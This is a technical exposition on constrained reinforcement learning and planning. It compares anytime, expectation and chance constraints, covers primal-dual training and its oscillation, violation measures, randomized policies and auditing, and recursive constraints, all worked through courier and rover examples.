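McMahan and Zhu state that optimal policies for expectation and chance constraints can exceed an anytime budget by any amount. For the expectation constraint, their proof uses a first step that costs B/(2δ) with probability δ, whatever the agent does. The expected cost of this step is B/2 for every δ, but the cost when it occurs grows without limit as δ shrinks. The example is flawed because when δ is below 1/2, that cost alone exceeds B, so no policy can meet the anytime constraint.

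The example works if the agent can avoid the large cost. Suppose it chooses once between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky action, with reward 1 and a probability δ of costing 2/δ. With an expectation budget of 2, the best policy always takes the risky action, because its average cost is δ × 2/δ = 2. At δ = 0.0001, one run in ten thousand costs 20,000. Under a chance constraint that allows a risk of δ, the risky action would be optimal however large the cost, but the anytime constraint forces the agent to take the safe action.

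Lowering the budget to prevent such violations can reduce the value to zero, as McMahan and Zhu show with their earlier example, in which the first step uses up the whole budget half the time. Suppose the budget is 2 and the second step offers a reward of 100 at a cost of 2. An anytime planner takes the reward whenever the first step cost nothing, and earns 50 on average. An expectation planner that works with the original state takes the reward with some probability p regardless of the first cost. Its average cost is 1 + 2p, and its total cost reaches 4 in a fraction p/2 of runs, so it can prevent violations only by setting p to 0, which earns nothing.

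| Expectation budget | p | Value | Runs with a total of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5% |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The planner eliminates the violations only by giving up all the reward. At a budget of 2, the anytime planner's policy is also optimal under the expectation constraint, since it has the same average cost and value as the coin-flip policy. But the linear program on the original state cannot represent this policy, because the policy's actions depend on the first cost.

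Lowering the budget of a chance constraint can be even less effective. Suppose the first step costs 2 in only 10% of runs, and the allowed risk is also 10%. With a budget of 2, the planner always takes the reward, so it earns 100 and its total cost reaches 4 in 10% of runs. With a budget of 1, the runs with a first cost of 2 are already over budget and account for all of the allowed risk. The planner still takes the reward in those runs, because spending more there doesn't raise the probability of exceeding the budget, but it must decline the reward in all the others. Its value falls to 10, while its total cost still reaches 4 in 10% of runs. An anytime planner with the original budget of 2 takes the reward only in the 90% of runs where the first step does not cost 2, and earns 90 without ever exceeding the budget.

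### A value that jumps

A planner making a single trip can take a slow road with reward 4 and cost 0, or an express road with reward 10 and a certain cost of 2. With an anytime budget of 2, the best value is 10, but with a budget of 1.99, it is 4. The same drop occurs if the budget stays at 2 and the cost rises to 2.01. Under an expectation constraint with a budget of 1.99, the planner could take the express road with probability 0.995 and the slow road otherwise, for an expected reward of 9.97.

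McMahan and Zhu use a one-step example of this kind to prove that the best anytime value is a discontinuous function of costs and budgets. The value is continuous in the rewards, because a small change in them changes every policy's average only slightly. The jumps rule out solving the problem directly with linear programming on the original state.

The courier's values show the same contrast when the budget falls by half a percent.

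| Constraint | Value at budget 2 | Value at budget 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 20 | 19.94 |
| Chance, at most 10% | 18.2 | 9.8 |
| Anytime | 17 | 8 |

At a budget of 1.99, a single cost of 2 is a violation, so a planner under the anytime constraint can never take the fast road. The chance-constrained problem has the same solution as at a budget of 0, so its value also jumps with the budget, although it changes continuously with the allowed risk. A planner who knows the costs only to within 1% cannot tell whether the anytime constraint gives a value of 17 or 8, and should solve the problem for several nearby budgets before relying on either figure.

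### Costs without an upper bound

The planner must discard any action whose cost has no upper limit. Suppose the fuel a road uses follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the tank holds 2. The probability that the car runs out is below 1 in 10^23, but the anytime constraint still rules out the road. If every road has unbounded fuel use, no policy is feasible.

Control engineers face the same problem in stochastic model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead under random disturbances. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) notes that a controller can in general satisfy constraints with probability one only if the disturbances are bounded. According to *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025), unbounded disturbances almost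 surely push the state out of any bounded set eventually.

The planner can cut off the cost distribution at some maximum, or switch to a chance constraint with a very small allowed risk. With a cut-off, the guarantee holds only while real costs stay below the assumed maximum, and the plan leaves out the remaining risk of a larger cost, which a chance constraint would at least make explicit as a number.

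### Why exact planning is hard

The list of running totals can become very long even when costs are bounded. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only one state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem as a chain of take-or-skip choices, as in Lu and Yi's reduction, and the derandomization lemma extends the result to randomized policies.

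Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent sees three items in turn, one with value 7 and weight 6 and two with value 5 and weight 5. An expectation planner takes the first item, which has the most value per unit of weight, and adds the second with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 11. An anytime planner that takes the first item has no room for either of the others, so its best plan is to skip the first and take the other two, for a value of 10. Under an anytime constraint, whether an item is worth taking depends on which others fit in the budget with it, so a simple ranking of the items is not enough.

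With one anytime constraint, the planner can at least find a feasible policy quickly, if one exists. McMahan shows that a single backward pass, much like the recursion for required budgets, finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. With two constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, because an action that saves one budget may use up the other.

McMahan and Zhu prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. At each step the agent adds the next number to one of two costs, each with a budget of half the total, so a feasible policy exists exactly when an equal split does. For the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, both budgets are 5, and a feasible policy adds the 3 and one 2 to one cost and the rest to the other.

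This result also rules out efficient approximation of the value. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best value would have to return a feasible policy whenever one exists, so it would solve the partition problem. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends anytime constraints to games and reports that computing a feasible policy is NP-hard even for two-player zero-sum games.

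### When costs have few digits

The hardness results rely on costs written with many digits. If the costs are short numbers, many histories lead to the same total and can share an entry in the table. McMahan and Zhu measure this with the cost diversity D, the largest number of different totals that can occur at any one step. With S states, A actions and at most n possible costs for each action, planning takes time proportional to

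H · S² · A · n · D.

If each cost has k binary digits, including any sign, and there are d constraints, then D is at most (H · 2^(k+1))^d. For example, costs in whole minutes below 64 need six binary digits, so 20 steps produce at most 20 × 2^7 = 2,560 totals. A second constraint of the same kind raises the limit to about 6.6 million.

Planning therefore takes polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. McMahan and Zhu remark that their algorithms are polynomial on real computers, which use a fixed number of digits. This is true but of little practical help, since the bound for 64-digit binary numbers contains a factor of 2^65. They acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many digits or constraints.

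### Exceeding the budget slightly

When costs have too many digits, McMahan and Zhu round each one down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ and apply the original budget to the rounded total. Rounding lowers each cost by less than ℓ, so over H steps the true total can exceed the budget by at most Hℓ. Setting ℓ = ε/H limits the excess to ε. For example, with two steps, a budget of 2 and ε = 0.5, the unit is 0.25. Costs of 1.2 and 0.9 become 1 and 0.75, so the planner counts the true total of 2.1 as 1.75 and accepts it.

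The resulting policy is worth at least as much as the best policy that respects the budget exactly, because rounding costs down never makes a feasible policy infeasible. If c_max is the largest possible cost, the number of rounded totals is at most

H² · c_max/ε + 2

for a single constraint. This count covers negative costs as well. An agent that has refuelled so much that even the largest cost at every remaining step could not break the budget no longer needs an exact total, so all such totals can share one entry.

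The method also handles costs with infinitely many possible values, as long as they have an upper bound. It takes polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and c_max grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. If the planner lets the total cost exceed the budget by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, c_max may be much larger, as long as it is at most a polynomial multiple of the budget. When no cost is negative, this limit on c_max doesn't exclude any action the agent could take, because an action that might cost more than the whole budget would already violate the constraint.

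Some condition of this kind is necessary when costs can be negative. In McMahan and Zhu's proof, the agent can start with a large refund that offsets large later costs. In the partition example, the numbers sum to 10, so the refund gives a cost and a reward of −10. Each number the agent then selects adds twice itself to both, and the budget is 1. With an allowed excess below 1, the total cost must stay below 2. The total reward must be at least 0, and so must the total cost, because the two are equal. Since every possible total is even, both must be exactly 0. The selected numbers must therefore sum to 5, as they would without the allowed excess, so the excess doesn't make the problem any easier.

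A planner who cannot accept any excess can run the same method with a budget of B − ε. The true total then never exceeds B, but the policy is only guaranteed to match the best value at the smaller budget. That value can be much lower, because the best value can jump with a small change in budget. With a budget of 2 and ε = 0.01, the courier would get a policy worth 8 instead of 17.

The loss was much smaller in McMahan and Zhu's experiments, which used knapsack-like problems with random rewards and costs between 0 and 1. They compared the rounding method, which achieves at least the optimal value, with the version that never exceeds the budget, which achieves at most the optimal value. With a 10% tolerance, budgets of 0.1 and 10, and 10 to 50 steps, the two values were close even in the worst of ten trials. Random items offer many selections with nearly the same weight and value, so a slightly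 smaller budget usually lowers the value only slightly. The courier has only a few possible totals, so ruling one out lowers the value much more.

The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, where up to 2^15 = 32,768 different totals can occur. The rounding method took about two seconds for 100 steps with a 10% tolerance. That test used a budget of 100, which no policy could exceed because each step costs at most 1, so it measures speed but not the quality of the policies.

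## Learning a constrained policy from data

Except for Lu and Yi's learner, which certifies risk from samples, every planner so far was given the probabilities of costs and next states. A reinforcement learner has to find its policy from the runs it observes. Primal-dual training, a widely used approach, searches for a policy and a penalty weight on cost at the same time. For the courier, the average of the policies it produces is optimal, but no single one of them is.

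### Primal-dual training

Training alternates between two updates. The primal update improves the policy at the current price λ, treating reward minus λ times cost as an ordinary reward. The dual update then changes the price to

max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − B)),

where η is a step size and the learner estimates the expected cost C(π) from recent runs. The price rises when the policy costs more than the budget and falls when it costs less.

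Suppose the courier's expected cost must be at most 1.2, the multiplier λ starts at 5 and the step size is 1. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current λ. That policy always chooses fast when λ is below 6 and always chooses slow when λ is above 6, and the two policies tie at λ = 6.

| Round | Price | Best policy | Expected cost | Value | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
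| 1 | 5.0 | Always fast | 2 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 | Always fast | 2 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 6.6 | Always slow | 0 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 5.4 | Always fast | 2 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | Always slow | 0 | 8 | 5.0 |

Round 6 starts with the multiplier at 5 again, so the pattern repeats. Over the five rounds the cost averages 1.2 and the value 15.2, which is the best possible within the budget. But each round uses either always fast, which exceeds the budget by 0.8, or always slow, which earns 7.2 less than the optimum. A smaller step size narrows the swings in the multiplier, but the policy's cost still jumps between 2 and 0.

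The average meets the budget because the price keeps a record of past overspending. Each dual update raises the price by at least η(C(π) − B), so adding up T rounds gives

average cost − B ≤ (final price − starting price) / (ηT).

The courier's price never exceeds 6.8, so after 1,000 rounds the average cost is at most 1.8/1,000 = 0.0018 over budget. This argument doesn't bound the cost of the policy in any particular round. If training stops at a random round, the last saved policy is over budget 60% of the time.

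Changing the policy gradually does not stop the oscillation. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as the policy violates the constraint, so by the time the policy reaches the right mix of actions, the multiplier is too high and the policy overshoots. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, demonstrate this with a single choice between two actions. One action earns a reward of 1, and the other adds 1 to a second quantity that must average at least 0.7. The best policy picks the first action 30% of the time. A standard primal-dual method with gradual updates kept oscillating around that policy in a test of 1,000 rounds.

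### When violations cancel

Researchers measure a learner's violations over T rounds in two ways:

signed violation = Σ (C(π_t) − B), positive violation = Σ max(0, C(π_t) − B).

In the signed sum, a round below budget makes up for a round above it. The positive sum rules out this compensation across episodes, as *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains. (CMDP is short for constrained MDP.) Regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best feasible policy, also has signed and positive versions.

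| Courier, 1,000 rounds | Signed | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 480 |
| Regret | 0 | 2,880 |

This learner scores perfectly on the signed measures but never improves on the positive ones. The signed measures suit a harm like carbon dioxide emissions, where only the total matters. They do not suit damage to the vehicle, because driving carefully for a week does not undo a crash.

Even a positive violation of zero does not mean that every run stays within the budget, because it concerns only each policy's expected cost.

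### Running the average correctly

The learner can turn the average into a usable policy by saving the policy from every round and drawing one at random before each run. For the courier, this gives the earlier mixture of always fast with probability 0.6 and always slow otherwise. The courier must draw again before each run, because a courier who draws once and keeps the result has a 60% chance of being stuck with a policy that exceeds the budget on average.

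Lu and colleagues object that this method requires storing every policy from training. With one constraint, however, two saved policies are enough. The small linear program from column generation can choose them and their weights from estimates of each policy's cost and value. Estimation errors can push the true cost over the budget, so it makes sense to plan for a slightly smaller budget.

Another option is to average the policies' occupancy measures, then normalize within each state to get action probabilities. Averaging the action probabilities directly gives a different policy, as it does under a chance constraint. Suppose the learner has saved the cautious policy and the always-slow policy, with expected costs of 1.5 and 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 0.75.

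Now average their action probabilities. The courier takes the fast road first with probability 1/2. If nothing is spent after the first trip, it takes the fast road again with probability 1/2, and if 2 is spent it takes the slow road. The first trip costs 1/2 on average. The courier starts the second trip with nothing spent in 3/4 of runs, so the expected total cost is

1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.875.

This policy would exceed a budget of 0.75. Of the two saved policies, the always-slow one reaches the second trip with nothing spent in every run, while the cautious one does so in only half. Occupancy measures account for this difference and give a probability of 1/3 for the second fast trip. The expected cost is then 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.75, which equals the budget.

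Even with one state, averaging the network weights of saved policies can give a different expected cost from drawing one of the policies at random. Suppose a policy has a single weight w and takes the fast road with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Three saved policies have w = 5 and go fast over 99% of the time, while two have w = −5 and almost never do. Drawing one of the five policies at random gives an expected cost of about 1.2. Averaging their weights gives w = 1, so the resulting policy goes fast with probability 0.73 and has an expected cost of 1.46. The relation between weights and costs is more complicated in a large network.

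### Putting the overspending into the state

Every price change also changes the reward that the learner tries to maximize. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, identify this as an obstacle to fast learning in processes that never end. Their remedy is to drop the changing price and add the accumulated overspending, z, to the state. If a step changes z to z′, the learner receives the reward

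r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ is a fixed penalty function with Φ(0) = 0. Over a long run all the intermediate penalties cancel, which leaves the total reward minus Φ at the final z.

The function Φ is zero when z is negative, grows quadratically up to a threshold W, and then grows linearly with slope Λ. Its slope is the penalty for one more unit of cost and never exceeds Λ, so the reward for a single step stays bounded.

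Suppose the courier makes its two trips every day, the budget is an average of 1.2 per day, and each fast trip counts as its mean cost of 1. With Λ = 12 and W = 100, the slope reaches 6 at z = 50. The benefit of more fast trips exceeds the added penalty only while z is below 50, so the learner aims for a total overspending of about 50, which is only 0.005 per day over 10,000 days. The courier still alternates between fast and slow trips, as in the training table, but now a single deterministic policy chooses between them based on z.

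The reward function on the augmented state never changes, and the learner knows how each action changes z, so it has to estimate only the original transition probabilities. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and signed violation both grow roughly as √T over T steps. The best earlier guarantee for a computationally efficient method in this class of processes was T^(2/3). At a million steps, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

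The method requires advance knowledge of the rewards and costs, along with measures of how much long-run values differ between states and how far below budget some policy can stay. The bound on computing time grows as T^(5/2), so ten times as many steps can take about 316 times as much computation.

In a test with 8 states, 2 actions and 32,000 steps, averaged over ten trials, the method had lower regret and violation than the team's earlier primal-dual algorithm. One competing algorithm collected more reward than the best feasible policy, but its violation grew linearly. The team also multiplied each algorithm's exploration bonus, which rewards trying uncertain actions, by factors from 0.1 to 10. The new method's regret and violation grew more slowly than T at every factor up to 1, while each competing algorithm's regret or violation grew linearly at some factor. The test and the theorem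 both let violations at some times be offset by slack at others, so neither rules out a long period of violation.

Another approach is to add the multiplier to the state. According to Yu and colleagues, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2024) train such a policy and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. For the courier, the policy could be to go fast if the multiplier is below 6 and slow otherwise. With the dual update still running, this policy repeats the five-round cycle forever, and its average cost and value are optimal. The guarantee holds in expectation over the long run. If an engineer freezes the multiplier at deployment, the courier either always goes fast or always goes slow.

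### Making the last policy converge

Regularization changes the training objective so that each price has one best policy, which varies smoothly with the price. The usual choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. If the courier takes the fast road with probability p, a trip is worth

4 + p(6 − λ) + τ · [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where τ sets the size of the bonus. The best p is 1/(1 + e^(−(6 − λ)/τ)).

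With τ = 1, a step size of 1 and a starting price of 5, the expected cost falls from 1.46 to 1.35, 1.28, 1.25 and on toward 1.2. The price settles at about 5.59 and p at 0.6. The last policy now has the optimal value of 15.2 without a mixture, but it randomizes on both trips, which is more often than the courier needs. An entropy bonus gives every action some probability in every state, including actions that are never worth taking, so in most problems it loses some reward.

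A smaller bonus reduces that loss but makes the policy more sensitive to the price. Near the courier's solution, raising the price by one unit lowers the expected cost by about 0.48/τ. The updates settle only if the step size is below about 4.2τ, so at τ = 0.1 they oscillate again with a step size of 1. Greater accuracy therefore requires smaller steps and more rounds.

Lu and colleagues add a second regularizer, which shrinks the multiplier λ slightly in each round. This speeds up convergence but leaves the policy above the limit by μλ, where μ is the strength of the shrinking. With μ = 0.01, the courier would settle at an expected cost of about 1.26. In their two-action example, which also uses μ = 0.01, the same formula gives about 0.69 for the second quantity instead of the required 0.7, so the convergence to zero violation they report is approximate.

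They prove how the number of policy updates grows with the required accuracy ε in discounted problems. The proof assumes that the learner can evaluate each policy exactly and that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint.

| Training method | Updates grow as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Solve for the best policy at each price | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| One policy update per price, good starting policy | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 times as many |
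| One policy update per price, any starting policy | 1/ε^5 | 32 times as many |

Some earlier proofs required every state to be a possible starting state, but these do not. The team's experiments don't test that improvement, because runs in both grid tasks (21 and 25 states) were equally likely to start in any state. With about 1,000 policy updates per method, the team's method approached the optimum fastest and without oscillating. The team had tuned each method by a grid search over its settings. Outside a simulator, such a search requires many training runs, each of which may violate the constraint.

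When the learner must also explore an unknown environment, the guarantees are weaker. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed to reach error ε from roughly 1/ε^14 to 1/ε^6 for problems with a finite table of states. Halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times as many. The method also covers large state spaces in which a limited set of features describes rewards and transitions. In a synthetic test, it oscillated more without regularization.

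### Keeping positive violations small

A convergent learner can still exceed the budget while it converges. One precaution is to train with a budget below the real one. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) do this in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and prove that a primal-dual method can come within ε of the optimal value with zero constraint violation. The method needs about 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε^5 for the best earlier zero-violation method, but it requires a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. For the courier, training with a budget of 1.15 instead of 1.2 lowers the best value by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

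A fixed margin gives up this reward in every episode. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) therefore uses a margin that shrinks with the episode number t as t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. After enough training, the total positive violation stays nearly constant, so the learner almost stops violating the constraint. But reward improves slowly. The bound on positive regret over T episodes grows as T^(5/6), so halving the average regret per episode can take 64 times as many episodes.

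Learners that solve a linear program avoid the oscillation because the program returns a randomized policy directly. According to *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* used this approach to obtain bounds of order √T on both positive regret and positive violation. The regret rate is much better than T^(5/6), but the violation rate is worse, and the learner must solve programs whose size grows with the number of states.

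Much of the total violation can occur early in training. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports positive regret and violation, averaged over ten runs, for learners that choose among controllers for a quadrotor and a building. On the quadrotor, the new method settled within 1,000 episodes, while the comparison method took about 10,000 and incurred more than half of its violation during that phase. On the building, the methods had similar regret at first, and the new method had the lowest regret from about 7,000 episodes on, with significantly less violation.

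### Learning a deterministic policy

A learner can also search only among deterministic policies, but no amount of data will recover the value the courier loses by not randomizing.

The loss can disappear when actions are continuous. If the courier could choose any speed between slow and fast, with reward and cost rising in proportion, driving both trips at a speed 60% of the way from slow to fast would match the optimal mixture without randomizing. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in small steps toward higher value, can train such a controller by adding random noise to its actions. The noise is then removed at deployment.

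Removing the noise changes the expected cost, so the learner should then recheck the constraint. If the cost of speed u is u², noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 raises the expected cost by 0.2² = 0.04. A controller that exactly met a budget of 1.2 during training therefore has an expected cost of 1.16 without the noise. If the cost instead levels off at high speeds, removing the noise can raise the expected cost and push the controller over budget.

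## Running a randomized policy and judging whether the coin flip is acceptable

The courier's best policy under a 10% chance constraint, worth 18.2, can be implemented in two ways. The dispatcher can draw a policy before departure, choosing always fast with probability 0.4 and the cautious policy otherwise. Or the courier can take the fast road first and toss a coin only if that trip costs 2, going fast again with probability 0.4. By Kuhn's theorem, every sequence of roads and costs has the same probability either way. Here, this is because always fast and the cautious policy differ only after a first cost of 2. The dispatcher's draw doesn't affect that cost, so the courier is following always fast in 40% of the runs where it occurs.

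The difference is what someone who sees the draw knows and when they know it. The table shows the risk of going over budget as that person would calculate it.

| Moment | One draw at the start | Draw after the first trip |
|---|---|---|
| On departure | 25% in 40% of runs, 0% in the rest | 10% in every run |
| After a first cost of 0 | 0% | 0% |
| After a first cost of 2 | 50% or 0%, depending on the draw | 20% |
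| On setting out again after a first cost of 2 | 50% or 0% | 50% or 0%, depending on the toss |

### Fleets, single missions and audits

A company with 1,000 runs a day can assign always fast to 400 runs and the cautious policy to 600, without flipping a coin. On average 100 runs go over budget, with a standard deviation of 8.7, compared with 9.5 if each run has its own draw. The company should avoid using one draw for the whole fleet, which can happen by accident if a software update selects one policy for every vehicle or if all vehicles start from the same random seed. With a single draw, about 250 runs go over budget on 40% of days, and none do on the other days. The chance constraint does not rule this out, because each run still has a 10% risk before the draw.

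For a single mission, the 10% risk applies only until someone sees the result of the draw. A director who sees "always fast" before launch has to approve a mission with a 25% risk. If she vetoes it, the cautious policy runs instead, worth 17, and randomizing has gained nothing. Tossing the coin later, after a first cost of 2, only postpones the problem, because an operator who sees the result can still overrule it. The extra 1.2 units of reward depend on someone carrying out the risky branch when the coin selects it.

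An auditor can test a start-of-run draw with fewer simulated runs. With 1,000 runs of the whole randomized policy, the auditor can estimate its risk with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. But the auditor can tell from the cautious policy's rule that it never goes over budget, and so can spend all 1,000 runs on always fast and multiply the observed risk by 0.4. This reduces the standard error to 0.55 points, which would take 3,000 runs of the whole policy. A policy that randomizes during the run also has an equivalent mixture, but the auditor has to work it out first, which is harder when the policy randomizes in many states.

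A log of roads and costs isn't enough to audit a run. In half of all runs, the first trip costs nothing and both policies behave alike, so an auditor can't tell which one was in force. In the other half, a courier who goes fast again may be obeying the draw or ignoring it. To reproduce or judge a run, the auditor needs the drawn policy or the random number behind each toss. The system has to record this before the trip, because someone could invent a draw afterwards to excuse a fast second trip.

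The system also has to store a start-of-run draw until the run ends. Suppose a courier tosses a fair coin to choose between "fast, then slow" and "slow, then fast". Neither schedule can exceed the budget of 2. If the system restarts between trips and draws again, the courier takes two fast trips in a quarter of runs and goes over budget in 6.25% of all runs. A policy that draws at each step doesn't need to store earlier draws. Main and Randour note that among finite-memory strategies, those that draw only at the start are strictly weaker than those that draw at each step, because some of the deterministic policies that replace endless coin tosses need infinite memory. This seldom matters for meeting constraints, since a mixture of a few finite-memory strategies is enough for many common payoffs.

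### Planning again in the middle of a run

Many controllers compute a new plan after every step. Suppose the courier does this after a first cost of 2 and applies the 10% limit to what remains of the run. A fast second trip now goes over budget half the time, so the courier may take it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. The value over the whole run is

10 + (10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4)/2 = 17.6,

down from 18.2, and the share of runs over budget is 5%, half of what the limit allows. The original plan accepted a 20% risk after a first cost of 2 because the risk after a first cost of 0 was zero. The new plan leaves out the runs that balanced the average.

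Replanning can also make a policy far too risky. Suppose a courier makes ten trips and can use a shortcut that ends in a crash 10% of the time. With a 10% limit on the chance of ever crashing, the plan can use the shortcut on only one trip. But if the courier takes it on the first trip, survives, and replans with the same 10% limit for the remaining trips, the new plan can use the shortcut again. If this happens on every trip, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though each plan met the limit.

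The same thing can happen under an expectation constraint. With an expected-cost budget of 1.2, the courier may start with the fast road and plan to take it again with probability 0.2. If the first trip costs nothing, the full 1.2 is unspent, so a new plan can take the fast road for certain. If the first trip costs 2, no plan meets the budget, and the courier presumably falls back on the slow road. The result is the cautious policy, whose expected cost is 1.5.

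### Bellman's principle with a constraint

In an unconstrained MDP, the rest of an optimal policy is itself optimal from every state the policy reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it is why replanning does no harm there. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies, even when the optimal policy is unique.

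*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example. The process first moves with probability 1/2 to a region where it receives no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a region with a reward of 10 per step. Action b leads to a region with a reward of 20 per step, where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

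When the constraint is evaluated from the start of the process, b is forbidden because it brings the average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. But an agent whose process began at y would choose b, since 10% is within the limit and the reward is double. The optimal action at y therefore depends on how the agent got there.

Chong and colleagues repair the principle by changing the limit along the way. If the agent reaches y with probability 1/2, and the other half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states, then the limit L that applies at y satisfies

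1/2 × 20% + 1/2 × L = 12.5%,

which gives L = 5%. With this residual limit, the original policy is optimal at y as well. The courier's residual limit after a first cost of 2 is 20%, and after a first cost of 0 it is 0%. A planner who wants to replan safely can store these numbers. It can also store the price of risk, since Chong and colleagues show that the same multiplier remains valid at every state the policy reaches. At the courier's price of 12, a fast second trip after a first cost of 2 is worth 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4, the same as a slow one, so the planner would still have to store the probability 0.4 that settles the tie.

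They doubt this would satisfy Haviv, who objected to the form of the constraint. An agent at y knows it will never enter the other region, but the time other runs spend there still rules out its better action. This conflicts with time consistency, the requirement that decisions not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. The residual limit can also become far too loose in states the process rarely reaches. If a first cost of 2 occurred in only one run in ten, the courier's residual limit there would be 100%, and the optimal policy would always go fast again, at a 50% risk.

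Haviv's remedy is to constrain each sample path (each run) separately, and he reports that this model keeps Bellman's principle. But read literally, a 12.5% limit on every run leaves no feasible policy in his example, because half the runs reach the region with 20% whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the agent can control. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead replaces the expectation in the constraint with a time-consistent measure of risk. It derives a "risk-to-go" for the remaining steps and also resolves Haviv's example.

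### A limit at every history

In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) apply the limit at every point of a run. They study partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives only noisy observations and must maintain a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states.

Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Rocks damage its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost may not exceed 5. Tunnel A has a higher reward but contains rocks with probability 1/2, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The optimal policy under an ordinary expectation constraint still takes tunnel A, because the expected cost is only 2 if the sensor reports no rocks, and the two average 5. They call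 this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

This optimal policy is deterministic, so banning randomization would not remove the problem. It arises because histories with low totals of the constrained quantity can offset those with high totals, which also happens under a randomized policy.

Their recursive constraint requires, after every history h that the policy can produce,

expected cost so far + expected remaining cost ≤ limit.

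Equivalently, the agent tracks an allowance that starts at the limit and falls by the expected cost of each action. The expected remaining cost may never exceed this allowance. With discounting, the agent also divides the allowance by the discount factor at each step. After a report of rocks, the rover's allowance is still 5, so tunnel A is forbidden. Once the allowance is part of the state, Bellman's principle holds again and the planner can work step by step.

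A deterministic optimal policy also exists whenever some policy meets the constraint. To prove this, Ho and colleagues take an optimal policy that randomizes after some history and split it into several policies, one for each action it might take there. Different actions lead to different later histories, and the limit applies to each history separately, so one action's low cost cannot offset another's high cost. Each of the split policies must therefore meet the constraint. As in the derandomization lemma, the planner can then keep the best of them at each such history without losing reward.

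If the agent observes its state and all its costs exactly, the recursive constraint is the same as an anytime constraint. The expected cost so far is then the running total, and since the remaining cost cannot be negative, the running total can never pass the limit. With a budget of 2, a courier who sees every cost ends up with the cautious policy. The two constraints differ when the agent is uncertain about its state. For example, under the recursive constraint, a rover that has good reason to expect a clear tunnel may enter it and still hit rocks.

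The experiments compare ARCS, the team's algorithm for recursive constraints, with five other methods on six problems. The table shows ARCS and two of the others, CGCP and replanned CGCP. CGCP is an existing algorithm for ordinary expectation constraints, and the replanned version reruns it at every step with an updated belief and allowance. Each cell gives the average reward, then the share of runs in which the allowance became negative.

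| Problem | CGCP | CGCP, replanned | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnel example | 12.00, 51% | 6.12, 0% | 10.00, 0% |
| Tiger | −1.69, 75% | −2.98, 14% | −5.75, 0% |
| RockSample (4,4) | 10.43, 51% | 1.68, 78% | 6.52, 0% |
| RockSample (5,7) | 11.98, 41% | 9.64, 18% | 11.77, 0% |
| RockSample (7,8) | 10.78, 36% | 11.17, 20% | 6.61, 0% |
| Tunnels | 1.61, 50% | 1.22, 31% | 1.03, 0% |

In the first row, replanning lowers the reward from 12 to about 6, although the rover could have earned 10 by choosing the other action at the start. According to the paper's text, replanning lowers the violation rate, but in the smallest RockSample problem the rate rises from 51% to 78%. Replanning with the wrong kind of limit can therefore reduce both reward and safety.

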